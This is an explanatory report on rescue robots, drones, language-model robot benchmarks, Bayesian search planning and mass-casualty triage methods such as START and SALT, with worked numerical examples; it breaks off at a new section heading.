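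Drivers controlled the robot remotely the whole time. They steered it through the dark building from beyond the safety radius, using its three built-in cameras and two radio relays on nearby roofs. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the pictures with them and confirmed which reactor and valve they were looking at. After about ten minutes the robot was in position, and it opened the valve despite debris and pipes in the way.

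One drone was supposed to fly indoors and give the drivers a second view, but the crew aborted the flight because the radio signal did not get through the building well enough. Another hovered outside and filmed a flowmeter, which confirmed that the gas was flowing.

The researchers had software that could have taken over part of the driving. They had built a module with laser scanners, thermal cameras and computers that could help map and explore a building. They left it off because it needed a Wi-Fi link, which nobody could set up over that distance in the time available, and because it had no protection against acid or firefighting water. The concern about acid was justified, because the mission damaged the robot's seals and tracks.

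Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that automatic travel to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, since they already knew where the reactor was. It would have made the mission easier by freeing the drivers to watch for hazards. But the drive took only ten minutes, and the mission's success probably depended on the locksmith's tool and the employee who knew the plant. It is hard to see how any of the missing software would have replaced either.

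### From ground robots to drones and image-reading software

Drones do not have to cross debris, which is what stopped the robots in Cologne. After earthquakes in Italy in 2012 and 2016, responders used both ground robots and drones to investigate damaged buildings. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall*, which reports on a site with hazardous substances, calls drones fundamentally important to rescue work. The team's vehicle carried a ground robot and a command post with two workstations where people could view the pictures on site.

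Flight rules, short battery life, bad weather and tall buildings restrict drones in cities. The view from above also lacks details that help a searcher recognise a particular person, such as their face or the way they walk. A drone may lose its signal after flying through a doorway, as the chemical plant showed.

A drone survey can also produce more pictures than a tired team can check carefully. Damage-mapping software is meant to help by finding the buildings in a drone or satellite image and grading the damage to each one, so that staff can look at the worst areas first. Similar programs mark shapes or warm patches that might be people. This kind of autonomy differs from driving because a pilot may still control the whole flight while a program determines which pictures a person sees first.

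How well such a program works depends heavily on its training images. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that training sets rarely contain burned or deformed objects, and they expect standard detection programs to do worse on such objects. They returned to the plant about a year later to photograph it and build a 3D map, and are considering collecting images of fire-damaged objects to test how much worse the programs do. Developers have trained most programs that detect people on footage from fixed surveillance cameras, so these programs work poorly with the motion and changing light in video from a moving robot.

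A good score on intact streets is therefore weak evidence about a burned factory or a collapsed block. A commander would need results from disasters of the same kind. Those results would need to count misses and false alarms separately, because a team wastes a visit if the program wrongly marks a building as damaged, but nobody may go to a collapsed house for days if the program marks it as intact.

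### What police searchers want from a fleet

Developers of robot fleets have rarely consulted the people who would command them. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers ranged from detectives who assist with searches to people who had served as incident commanders. They search for people missing in towns, often children or people with dementia, not for people under rubble.

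Each session lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers showed a few slides about affordable ground robots and asked the officers to describe real searches step by step. They also asked how the officers would deploy three robots in a search of a residential area. To protect confidentiality, they made no recordings. Two researchers took notes independently while a third led the discussion, and all three compared notes immediately afterwards.

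The officers described four main difficulties:

- They rarely have enough people to cover all the likely places at once.
- Commanders must keep every team up to date while the plan changes with each sighting or empty search.
- Missing people often do not behave as the standard reference book on lost persons predicts.
- Searchers get tired and may overlook someone, and a person who is still walking can enter an area that a team has already checked.

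One officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter". The researchers concluded that robots would be most useful for dull, repetitive work, such as patrolling pavements and pond edges or rescanning an area. Officers could then focus on interviewing families and coordinating teams.

The study derives six design requirements from this. A fleet should update its routes as news comes in and give the reason for each change. It should carry out tasks with only light supervision. Commanders should be able to direct robots and human teams from the same map and edit the missing person's profile as they learn more. Possible sightings should reach officers as leads that they can dismiss. The system should record who approved each change to the plan and on what evidence.

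Zhou and colleagues argue that robots which need constant driving would add to the workload they are supposed to reduce. Their argument supports supervised autonomy and seems to conflict with the preference for teleoperation that Murphy found among responders. The seven rescue experts in the review that Nosengo reports on had little interest in centrally organised robot teams and preferred single machines that they could deploy independently. The difference may be due to the task, since a driver may see something unexpected at any moment in rubble but has very little to decide on a robot's third trip along the same pavement.

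The study is more useful for understanding what burdens these officers than what would help them. None of the five agencies had a robot fleet to try, so the officers were reacting to a hypothetical one, and the requirements are the researchers' interpretation. New York police tried the K5, a 400-pound patrol robot, in a subway station. The study cites it as a sophisticated machine that met public scepticism and was of limited use in the field.

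### What contests and standard tests measure

Fukushima prompted DARPA to run its Robotics Challenge, whose final took place in California in June 2015. A Packbot was inside the plant within six weeks, but the Packbots were there to take readings, and DARPA wanted robots that could do repairs. *Korean team wins DARPA Robotic Challenge* (Tobe, 2015) therefore goes too far in saying that no robots were available at Fukushima for months.

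Each robot had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, cross rubble, climb stairs and do a surprise task, which on one day was pulling down a lever. Each task earned one point. Three of the 24 teams scored all eight points, and the winner, KAIST from South Korea, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Every team had at least ten members. The robots were so slow that the DARPA official in charge compared the event to watching a golf match. Another DARPA official, Brad Tousley, said there was "a long way to go". DARPA later held contests on underground exploration and on triage.

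A contest like this shows what robots can do on a good day, but standard test methods are better suited to helping a fire chief decide which one to buy. A committee of the standards body ASTM, chaired by Adam Jacoff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops courses that anyone can rebuild. Each course tests a particular set of skills, such as crossing uneven ground or climbing stairs, so a buyer can compare two robots that never competed against each other. This is close to Murphy's advice to measure features common to many disaster sites.

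RoboCup Rescue, an annual contest, bases many of its courses on these methods. The 2026 event in South Korea drew 23 teams (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *SPARC*, 2026). In the first rounds, a team typically makes four runs in each of ten lanes, which include gravel, stairs, doors and a maze. The best teams then run longer sequences that combine several lanes.

The winning robot, a Unitree A2-W, has four legs with a wheel on each. Its navigation software builds a map of the terrain, estimates how far each possible step of the route would tilt the robot, and picks a short and safe path. The team tested this software at a related contest for legged robots, which has fewer lanes and simpler rules. On flat lanes, every autonomous trial succeeded, and round trips averaged about three minutes. When the organisers tilted some lanes, 7 of 10 trials succeeded (not counting the lane with rotating ramps),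 and the trips took four to five minutes.

That is progress since 2004, when Murphy called autonomous control unrealistic. The conditions are still much easier than those in a collapsed building. The lanes have at least 90 cm of clearance, far more than many voids at the World Trade Center had. The robot weighs about 52 kg, so the first crew could not have carried it in their backpacks. The software can also use a map made in advance, which nobody has for a building that has just collapsed.

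RoboCup Rescue is developing a second contest, SPARC, in which every team will use the A2-W, making it easier to tell good software from good hardware. The planned scoring favours autonomy but gives some points for teleoperation. Wang and colleagues want organisers to report autonomous and teleoperated scores separately, because a high combined score could simply mean that a team has a skilled driver.

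### How well can AI models control a robot now?

Until recently, engineers had to write or train the control software for each kind of task. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now do some of this work from a plain instruction. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of these models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

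Each model attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, it had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. The models were much worse at handling objects. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that the models put a box on a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions described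 it as fragile. It would be reckless to let such a system move an injured person.

Longer jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on November 28, 2026, gave nine models 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the results:

| Test | What the model had to do | Best result |
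|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Single tasks with a simulated humanoid | 61 of 100 |
| Robots' Last Exam | Single steps from a prepared starting point | 46 of 80 |
| Robots' Last Exam | Whole jobs with free-floating grippers | 5 of 16 |
| Robots' Last Exam | Whole jobs with a simulated robot body | 0 of 16 |

Whole jobs go much worse than single steps, partly because a small error early on can make every later step impossible. The valve mission in Germany, for example, required getting upstairs, finding the right reactor, lining up the tool and turning the lever without hitting anything.

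A model's performance also depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the company Robocurve asked GPT-6.2 Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Current results may therefore understate what existing models could do.

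The first GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, had two limits that matter especially at a disaster. It had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It was also far too large to run on the robot itself. A robot that relied on it would need a smaller model on board for when the connection dropped, which in rubble may be most of the time.

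None of these tests included rubble, smoke or casualties. They suggest a robot could now walk through an intact building with little help, which would have been useful in the offices around the World Trade Center, but they give no reason to expect that it could free anyone.

### Why real use lags behind the laboratory

Many robots outside disaster work also depend on people to direct them. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts or work by teleoperation. Rescue robots face additional obstacles, and the rarity of disasters makes most of them worse.

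Rescuers will not adopt a tool they cannot depend on. In the interviews Nosengo reports, the main factors in adoption were robustness and ease of use, and even a reliable machine had to offer something new or outperform people at the same task. Research robots seldom meet that standard. Laboratories leave their robots unsealed so they can modify them faster, and the robots' software does not have to work every time. The German team, for example, had to leave its module behind even though it had the most advanced functions available.

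A robot's cost includes much more than its purchase price. A small police department also needs a robot that is easy to maintain, quick to deploy and seldom out of service. After the robot has worked at a contaminated site, someone has to clean it and replace the damaged parts. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest cheap, disposable sensor modules, which would let a team send a robot into danger without risking an expensive laser scanner.

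Few agencies want to pay for a machine they may need once in ten years, so responders have nearly always borrowed one. As a result, the people at the site have not practised with the robot. At Fukushima, the drivers had only a video to learn from. The valve mission avoided this problem because the robot came with its own drivers and the local services already belonged to the same network.

Exercises can replace some of the missing experience. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), based on a field exercise, urges researchers to test their robots alongside responders in realistic settings, so that each side learns what the other needs. It also recommends combining teleoperation with autonomy, so that the team can switch between them when something unforeseen happens. Everyday use would probably help even more. A department that sends its robot to ordinary fires and missing-person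 searches will have trained drivers and a working machine when a building collapses, and will know which tasks it can leave to the software.

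## How should a machine choose where to search first?

A rescue department could partly leave the choice of where to search next to software, because the mathematics behind it is old and well tested. The US Navy developed it during the Second World War to find enemy submarines, and Koopman later published it in *The Theory of Search*, a series of three papers completed in 1957. The program that the US Coast Guard uses to plan searches at sea takes the same approach, according to *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014). The method is for finding people, not for ranking the injured once rescuers have found them.

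### The rule for one searcher

A planner divides the area into places and gives each one a probability that the missing person is there. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the map. For each place, the planner also needs the probability that one search would detect someone who is there, and the time that search would take.

Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives the rule that finds the person soonest on average. Multiply the probability by the detection chance, divide by the time, and search the place with the highest result. This is the chance of success per minute. Here is an example with one missing person and three places:

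| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person is there | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of detection if they are | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minutes per look | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success per minute | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

The machine should search B first, then C, then A. The person is most likely to be in A, but A comes last because searching it takes twice as long and misses four people in ten.

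If the look at B finds nothing, the map has to change. Under Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies B's probability by the chance of a miss, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The three numbers now add up to only 0.73, so the planner divides each of them by 0.73. B falls to 0.04, and A and C rise even though nobody has looked there. The same calculation follows every failed look:

| | A | B | C | Search next |
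|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| Nothing found in B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.27 | C |
| Nothing found in C | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | A |
| Nothing found in A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A again |

A searcher who follows this order has a 45% chance of finding the person within 20 minutes, compared with 30% for one who starts with A. After 40 minutes, both have looked everywhere once and have a 75% chance of having found the person. The rule therefore saves time, but it does not raise the chance of success when there is time to look everywhere.

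In the 1960s, David Blackwell and W. L. Black each proved the rule that a searcher should look next wherever the chance of finding the person per minute is highest. It works because each further look at the same place has a lower chance of success than the last. A planner can therefore sort all possible looks by chance per minute and follow that order, and the first look at a place will always come before the second. The proof assumes that the person stays put, that moving between places takes no time, and that every look is an independent attempt.

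### When time runs out faster in one place

Under the rule, finding a person after 40 minutes differs from finding one after ten only in the delay. Suppose A is filling with smoke, so that the chance of surviving there halves every 20 minutes, while a person in B or C is in no immediate danger. The planner should now count expected rescues by multiplying the chance of finding the person in each look by the chance that they are still alive when it ends.

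The machine should now search A first. A then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and B and C add 0.27 and 0.18, for a total of 0.60. If the machine searches in the order B, C, A, it finishes A after 40 minutes, when survival there is down to a quarter, so A contributes only 0.075 and the total is 0.525.

The example is a little extreme, because waiting does not reduce survival at B or C. If survival halved every 20 minutes in all three places, B, C, A would again be the better order, with 0.36 expected rescues against 0.29 for A, B, C. Urgency changes the order only when it differs between places. A machine therefore needs information on which places have fire, gas or rising water, because a general warning that time is short does not help it choose. The survival rates will mostly be guesses by people at the site. A planner should show how much a guess would have to change to alter the order,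 so that a commander knows which guesses to question.

### Adding travel, moving people and a choice of looks

Searchers have to travel, so where they look first affects how long it takes to reach the next place. A drone that always goes to the best next place can end up far from everything else worth searching. Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, tested how much this matters in simulated drone searches. One planner always chose the place with the highest probability of detection per minute, including travel time, and found 49% of the victims. Another planned whole routes and found 56%, although the first planner made 44% more observations.

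Revising the route during the flight brought no measurable gain over a fixed route. All the planners had the same total computing time, so each revision left less time to work out a good route. This result is weak evidence for keeping a fixed plan in a real search, where a new sighting may change the map far more than a drone's own unsuccessful searches do.

The goal given to the planner mattered much more. When the goal was the shortest route that covered at least a tenth of the probability, a single drone revised its route 64 times, made 126 observations and found under 5% of the victims, because it kept circling ground that was easy to reach. When the goal was to cover as much probability as its battery allowed, the same drone found almost 80%.

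Engineers call the general version of this problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine cannot directly observe the true state of the world, such as where the person is. After each action, it gets an imperfect observation and updates its probability map, known as its belief. It then chooses the action with the best expected result over the rest of the mission. Exact solutions are practical only for very small problems, so planners often simulate many possible futures from the current map and choose the action with the best average result.

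This method can also choose how closely to look. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) uses it to control the zoom of a drone's camera. A wide view covers a lot of ground but is unreliable for small objects, while a narrow view is reliable but slow. In a photorealistic simulator, the planner found a helipad in far fewer steps than standard methods for detecting tiny objects, but a helipad is much easier to recognise than a person half covered in dust.

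If the person moves, the machine has to spread the probabilities on its map outward between looks. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) does this for people who fall overboard and drift. Its method finds the person more than 80% of the time even if the drone starts 20 minutes late. A flood is the closest match on land. Someone trapped under concrete doesn't move, so the simpler rule is enough.

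### Dividing the work among several robots

An additional robot helps only if it searches a different area. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulated four robots searching for 20 people on 216 maps of rooms and corridors with a spreading fire. Robots that worked independently found every survivor before the time limit in 50.5% of runs. Sharing one map raised this to 75.9%, and having a central program also assign areas raised it to 91.7%. All three figures somewhat overstate success, because a run could count as complete even if some of the 20 people had died before any robot found them.

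Faster exploration did not always lead to more rescues. In another of their tests, only one of the four robots could lead people out. Central task assignment helped the team explore faster, but the robots rescued an average of 2.21 of ten people per run, compared with 2.83 when they worked independently. Scoring only the area covered would have ranked the worse team higher. Dimša and colleagues suggest that the program should consider the rescue workload when it assigns tasks. This seems essential at a collapse, where freeing one person can take ten hours. Finding a sixth person does little good while every crew is still digging for the first five, unless crews change where they dig as a result.

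The central program also needs a working communication link to the robots. Robots that lose contact can search areas assigned before launch, with less overlap than if all four searched independently.

### Policies learned by trial and error

A robot can decide faster if it follows a policy learned through trial and error in simulation instead of planning ahead at each step. Dimša and colleagues found that a learned policy chose each action in 12 milliseconds, while a planner took 274. But the planner found every victim in time in 94% of runs, and the learned policy in only 43%. The learned policy also averaged about 118 collisions per run. A safety check that replaced its dangerous moves prevented collisions with walls and victims, but lowered its success rate to 30%. A quarter of a second per decision hardly matters to a robot crawling through rubble, so the planner looks like the better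 choice there.

Learned policies also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. In *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments*, Mendoza, Kalanther and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of simulated drones to find one person fleeing a fire. One drone searched a wide area from high up, and the other flew low to meet the person. The drones succeeded in 71% of runs under the conditions they had trained on. When the person could start anywhere and head in any direction, the success rate fell to just over 40%, even though the simulation gave the drones perfect communication. A real disaster will usually differ from the training conditions in more ways than the person's starting point and direction.

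### Taking hints from responders

Much of what rescuers know about a site is not on any map. A neighbour may have heard knocking, or a foreman may know that the night shift eats in the basement. Language models can be used to turn such accounts into probabilities.

Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, simulated two drones and two ground robots that received instructions such as to prioritize victims near a collapsed factory. With a language model interpreting the instructions, the team covered 92.5% of the area and rescued 88–92% of the victims. A similar system without language covered 78.2% and rescued 65–70%. Part of the gain came from the useful information in the instructions, which the second system could not use.

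The team adjusted to new instructions within a few steps in about 70–72% of cases. That rate may be acceptable for a suggestion about where to look, but it is far too low for an order to stay out of a chemical spill. Such an order should be programmed into the navigation software as a hard limit, without a language model interpreting it.

In *BGC-Nav* (2026), a high-flying drone compares its pictures with a verbal account of where victims were last seen, then builds a map from the comparison to guide a lower-flying drone. A mistake by the model would send both drones the wrong way.

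*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this kind of mistake. In its example, a drone looking for an elderly man photographs broken glasses beside a path. Language models describe the glasses, classify them as relevant because the man wears glasses, and propose searching two stretches of trail and part of a lake. A separate program calculates how likely the man is to be in those areas, based on how far he could have walked over that terrain and how strongly people like him tend to follow trails, roads or shorelines. Another program estimates the time and battery power needed. If the proposal looks improbable or wasteful, it goes to a person.

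The check's main strength is that it is independent of the language model, which may repeat its error if asked to review its own answer. But the check relies on assumptions about how lost people behave, which the police officers in Zhou and colleagues' study had often found wrong. A clue in an unlikely place may be a mistake by the model or the best evidence that the map is wrong. Sending the clue to a person is sensible as long as that person can see the photograph, not just the plan's poor score.

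### When the map is wrong

All of these methods start from a map of where the person is likely to be, and somebody had to make up that map. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, stresses that a plan can be optimal for the chosen map without giving the best real chance of finding the person. The map's probabilities can't be measured in repeated tests, as a detector's performance can, because nobody can rerun a disaster to see how often the person ends up in each place.

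Hong's formulas show how much a planner can gain or lose by trusting a map of where a missing person is likely to be. Suppose there are two equal sectors, and the chance of detecting the person after y hours in the right one is 1 − e^(−y). The map gives a 70% chance that the person is in the first sector. With two hours available, the best plan is to search the first sector for 51 minutes and then divide the remaining time equally between the two. If the map's probabilities are right, the overall chance of success is 66%, three points higher than the 63% from splitting the two hours evenly. If the person is actually in the second sector, the chance is 44%, 19 points lower than with an even split.

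Dantas and colleagues tested the same problem by giving their drones maps with different faults:

| Map given to the planner | Victims found |
|---|---|
| Exact | 52.5% |
| Moderate random errors | 48.4% |
| Moderate bias | 44.5% |
| Large random errors | 41.0% |
| No map (all places equal) | 37.6% |
| Strong bias | 20.2% |

Random errors in the map did limited damage because they were scattered, so the places that really were likely still stood out. A strong bias, which shifts probability consistently in one direction, left the drones doing little more than half as well as they did with no map. The researchers advise treating all places as equally likely when the information is highly questionable. However, a moderately biased map still did better than none, and a commander cannot measure during a search whether the bias is moderate or strong.

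It is usually safer to combine detailed information with the assumption that the target could be anywhere in the search area. When Stone and colleagues mapped where an Air France airliner might have sunk in the Atlantic in 2009, they gave 35% of the weight to the assumption that it could be anywhere within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. The rest went to data from earlier crashes and the drift of bodies. Such a mixture slows the search somewhat if the detailed information is right, but no place starts with a probability close to zero. By contrast, searchers in 2010 started with a rectangle that experts had given a 95% chance of containing the wreck, and the wreck was not there.

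Lidbetter's review describes a more radical option, in which the searcher ignores the map and picks the starting place at random. If searching the right place always found the person, a searcher in the example could start with A half the time and with B or C a quarter of the time each, then continue round the circle. The search would take 27.5 minutes on average, wherever the person was. Errors in the map could not affect this plan, but it also makes no use of what the responders know, and few commanders would want to tell a family that their street was searched last because of a random draw.

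A map can also leave out the person's true location. The worked example assumed that the person was in A, B or C. *Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* (2026) describes a drone system that includes the possibility that the target is outside the search area. If we give "elsewhere" 10% in the example and scale down the other three probabilities to fit, one failed look in each place raises it to 31%. During the search at La Conchita for six people who were on holiday, a program with this option would have shown a rising probability that they were elsewhere, giving searchers more reason to telephone relatives.

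### When the detector is worse than the planner believes

When an overconfident detector misses a person, the planner almost rules out that place and sends the machine to search elsewhere.

This happened in the search for the Air France wreck. Ships listened for the flight recorders' two beacons in an area that included the wreck, but heard nothing. Stone's team wrote that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic, so they capped each sensor's reliability at 90%. Allowing for beacons destroyed in the crash, they put the chance of detection at 77%. But apparently neither beacon was working, so hearing nothing was not evidence that the plane was elsewhere.

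The team doubted the beacons and drew a second map on the assumption that they had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week. Welsh (2014) pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who had treated the area as already cleared would not have found it.

In hindsight, Stone's team thought they should have calculated the chance of beacon failure and the position of the wreck together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) repeats that this would have been better than handing over two maps. In the worked example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot's sensor is broken. After a failed look, B's probability is 11%, not 4%, and the chance that the sensor is broken rises to 26%. If the same robot looks again and finds nothing, B's probability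 falls only to 8%. Both looks may have failed for the same reason, so a second look should use a different sensor or a dog where possible. The same applies when a slab hides someone from every camera.

Positive reports need similar care. A detector might spot nine out of ten people but also raise a false alarm in 5% of empty places. If it reports someone where the map gave a 1% chance of finding a person, the report has only about a 15% chance of being right. That is enough to justify a second look, but not to pull a crew off another site.

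Rasul and Yoon propose a planner that keeps a running tally of a detection program's correct detections, misses and false alarms for each apparent size of the target. The planner uses the resulting rates to update the map, instead of relying on the confidence score that the program attaches to its own answers. This is a good solution in tests, where someone knows the right answer. At a disaster, crews check the reports and soon discover the false alarms, but they may never learn of the misses. A tally built only from real missions would therefore tend to make the detector look better than it is.

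### People who leave fewer traces

A map can be biased towards some people over others. Phone signals, for example, arrive quickly after an earthquake and cover a whole city. But a map based on them favours people with a charged, undamaged phone and a working network, and it may overlook young children entirely.

Suppose two collapsed buildings hold ten people each, and eight people in the first building have working phones but only four in the second do. A map that counts phones gives the first building two-thirds of the probability, although both need the same search effort. If planners know the share of residents in each building with working phones, they can divide the phone count by that share to get the number of people. But they will seldom know the share on the day, and the estimate for a building with no signals stays at zero even if they do. Planners therefore need a second source,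 such as a residents' list or an estimate of who would be at home at that hour.

A map built from family interviews, like the Israeli team's at Surfside, will also be vaguer about people whose relatives nobody has reached. Searchers should interview more families, and until they do, the machine should not treat missing information as a low probability that someone is there.

Even with a perfectly accurate map, the chance-per-minute rule can leave the same people until last, because it postpones places that are slow or difficult to search, such as deep basements and buildings behind blocked roads. One answer is to guarantee every place a first look before any place gets a third or fourth. INSARAG's rapid search already works somewhat like this.

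Guaranteeing every place at least one visit may make a search only slightly less effective. Dantas and colleagues, who were not studying fairness, compared plans that had to visit every place with plans that could skip some. With ten places, the guarantee reduced the score for probability covered from 0.770 to 0.750 under a tight time limit, and from 0.815 to 0.785 under a looser one. The loss would be larger in a city with thousands of damaged buildings, which might have to guarantee a visit to each block instead of each house. The software would also count one drone pass over a collapsed house as a visit, even though the pass could not rule out a survivor in the basement.

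## How should a machine rank injured people when there is not enough care?

In everyday emergencies, ambulance crews look for the care that gives each patient the best outcome. This approach fails in a mass-casualty incident because treating one person makes another wait, so the right order depends on the whole group and on how much care is available. *Toward a national standard in primary mass casualty triage* warns that it is still tempting to treat disaster care as everyday care, "just more of it".

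### START, step by step

A fire department and a hospital in California introduced Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, or START, in 1983. Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021), in *METASTART*, call it the most popular disaster triage method in the world. The responder works through five checks and stops as soon as one of them settles the colour of the tag. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*, give them in this order:

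1. A person who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. If the person is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. The tag is red (immediate) if breathing starts and black (dead or expected to die) if it does not.
3. More than 30 breaths a minute means red.
4. No pulse at the wrist means red. So does slow refill, when pressed skin takes over two seconds to regain its colour.
5. A person who cannot follow simple commands gets red, and one who can gets yellow (delayed).

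A 70-year-old with a crushed leg who cannot walk, takes 22 breaths a minute, has normal refill and follows commands is therefore yellow.

A few lines of code can apply these rules perfectly, but only if the readings are right. A drone can see whether someone walks. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (Tucker, 2026) describes the robots in DARPA's Triage Challenge, which also try to measure vital signs. But a drone can't open an airway, so it can't complete the second check. If it sees no breathing, it should report that and leave the decision to assign a black tag to a person.

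The first check can miss severe injuries. In Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, a critic of START points out that someone with a severed arm would be tagged green if they could walk across a parking lot. A machine that sorted a crowd by movement alone would make the same mistake with anyone who was badly injured but could still walk.

### What SALT adds

SALT stands for Sort, Assess, Lifesaving Interventions, Treatment/Transport. According to the flow chart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, responders begin by sorting the whole crowd. They assess people who are lying still first, people who wave or move with purpose second, and people who can walk third.

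At each patient, the responder first does whatever quick treatment could save a life, such as stopping heavy bleeding or opening the airway. University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage* also lists relieving pressure in the chest. A patient who still isn't breathing counts as dead. For everyone else there are four checks:

- Does the patient follow commands or move with purpose?
- Is there a pulse in a limb?
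- Is the patient free of serious breathing trouble?
- Is major bleeding under control?

Patients who pass all four checks are "delayed", or "minimal" if their injuries are minor. If a patient fails any check, the responder judges whether they are likely to survive with the resources available. Those who are likely to survive are "immediate" and, according to EMS1, go to the casualty collection point first. The others are "expectant", which means responders expect them to die.

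Unlike START, SALT includes a question about available resources, so the same patient could be classed as immediate when two surgeons are free and expectant when none is. A machine using SALT would therefore need an up-to-date count of staff, supplies and ambulances, and should reassess expectant patients whenever more help arrives.

### How often the tags are wrong

Franc and colleagues combined the results of 32 studies of START. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* covers a series of full-scale exercises, and *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes an American study of real trauma patients. In *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, a nurse with no previous SALT training used the method on 100 patients.

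| Test | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, pooled studies | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| START, 1,090 simulated casualties | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| START, 100 trauma patients | not given | 12% | 33% |
| SALT, one nurse, 100 patients | 62% | 5% | 33% |

The pooled figure covers results ranging from 27% to 99% correct. Yellow was the hardest category, at 66%, compared with 80% for red and 87% for green. Other recent studies of SALT found accuracy of 52% to 79%. The nurse got only 23% of the red patients right.

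START did much better in the exercises than with the trauma patients, perhaps because organisers give actors symptoms that fit the categories. The studies may also have defined a correct tag differently. Most of the pooled studies used simulated patients, and those that explained how they defined a correct tag usually relied on expert opinion. The pooled studies are better evidence of how consistently people apply START than of whether it saves lives.

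There is little evidence from real disasters. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes a train crash in the United States where START ranked many people too high. START identified every patient who belonged in red, but the margin of error on that result ran from 16% to 100%, the range you would expect from only two such patients.

Designers of triage methods have mostly tried to avoid ranking people too low. However, *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* points out that ranking too many people high can overwhelm hospitals and also cause deaths. A machine shouldn't tag everyone red when in doubt, because the tags wouldn't help a medic choose whom to treat first.

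Simple software might reduce these errors. Franc and colleagues cite a trial of 1,491 emergency department patients in which an electronic version of a Canadian triage scale raised accuracy from 75.4% to 92.7%. But another study compared electronic and manual triage directly and found no significant improvement.

### Why the worst injured should not always go first

Suppose one medic can treat one person now and another in 20 minutes. A is badly hurt and B is worse, and B's chance of surviving with immediate treatment could be either of two values:

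| | Chance if treated now | Chance if treated in 20 minutes | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B, better case | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B, worse case | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the better case, treating B first gives 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 expected survivors. Treating A first gives 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, so B should be treated first. In the worse case, treating B first gives only 0.80, so A should be treated first.

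Ranking by severity would put B first in both cases and lose 0.15 expected lives in the worse one. Ranking by chance of survival would put A first in both and lose 0.15 expected lives in the better one. To save the most lives when treatments take equally long, the medic should start with the person whose chance of survival would fall more by waiting.

Treatments often take different amounts of time, so the planner has to count the minutes each one takes, as it does when choosing where to search. Suppose B needs 40 minutes of care and A's chance keeps falling at the same rate, to 0.30. Treating B first then gives 0.80 even in the better case, so A should go first.

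START can't rank A and B if both are tagged red. SALT's question about survival helps more, but the answer can only be yes or no. The Sacco Triage Method uses a computer to score each patient from vital signs and the resources available. Franc and colleagues think it may be more accurate, but they found few published studies of it. Any such method needs good survival estimates, and studies of START seldom tested even whether its tags predict who needs treatment.

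### When a second look is worth the time

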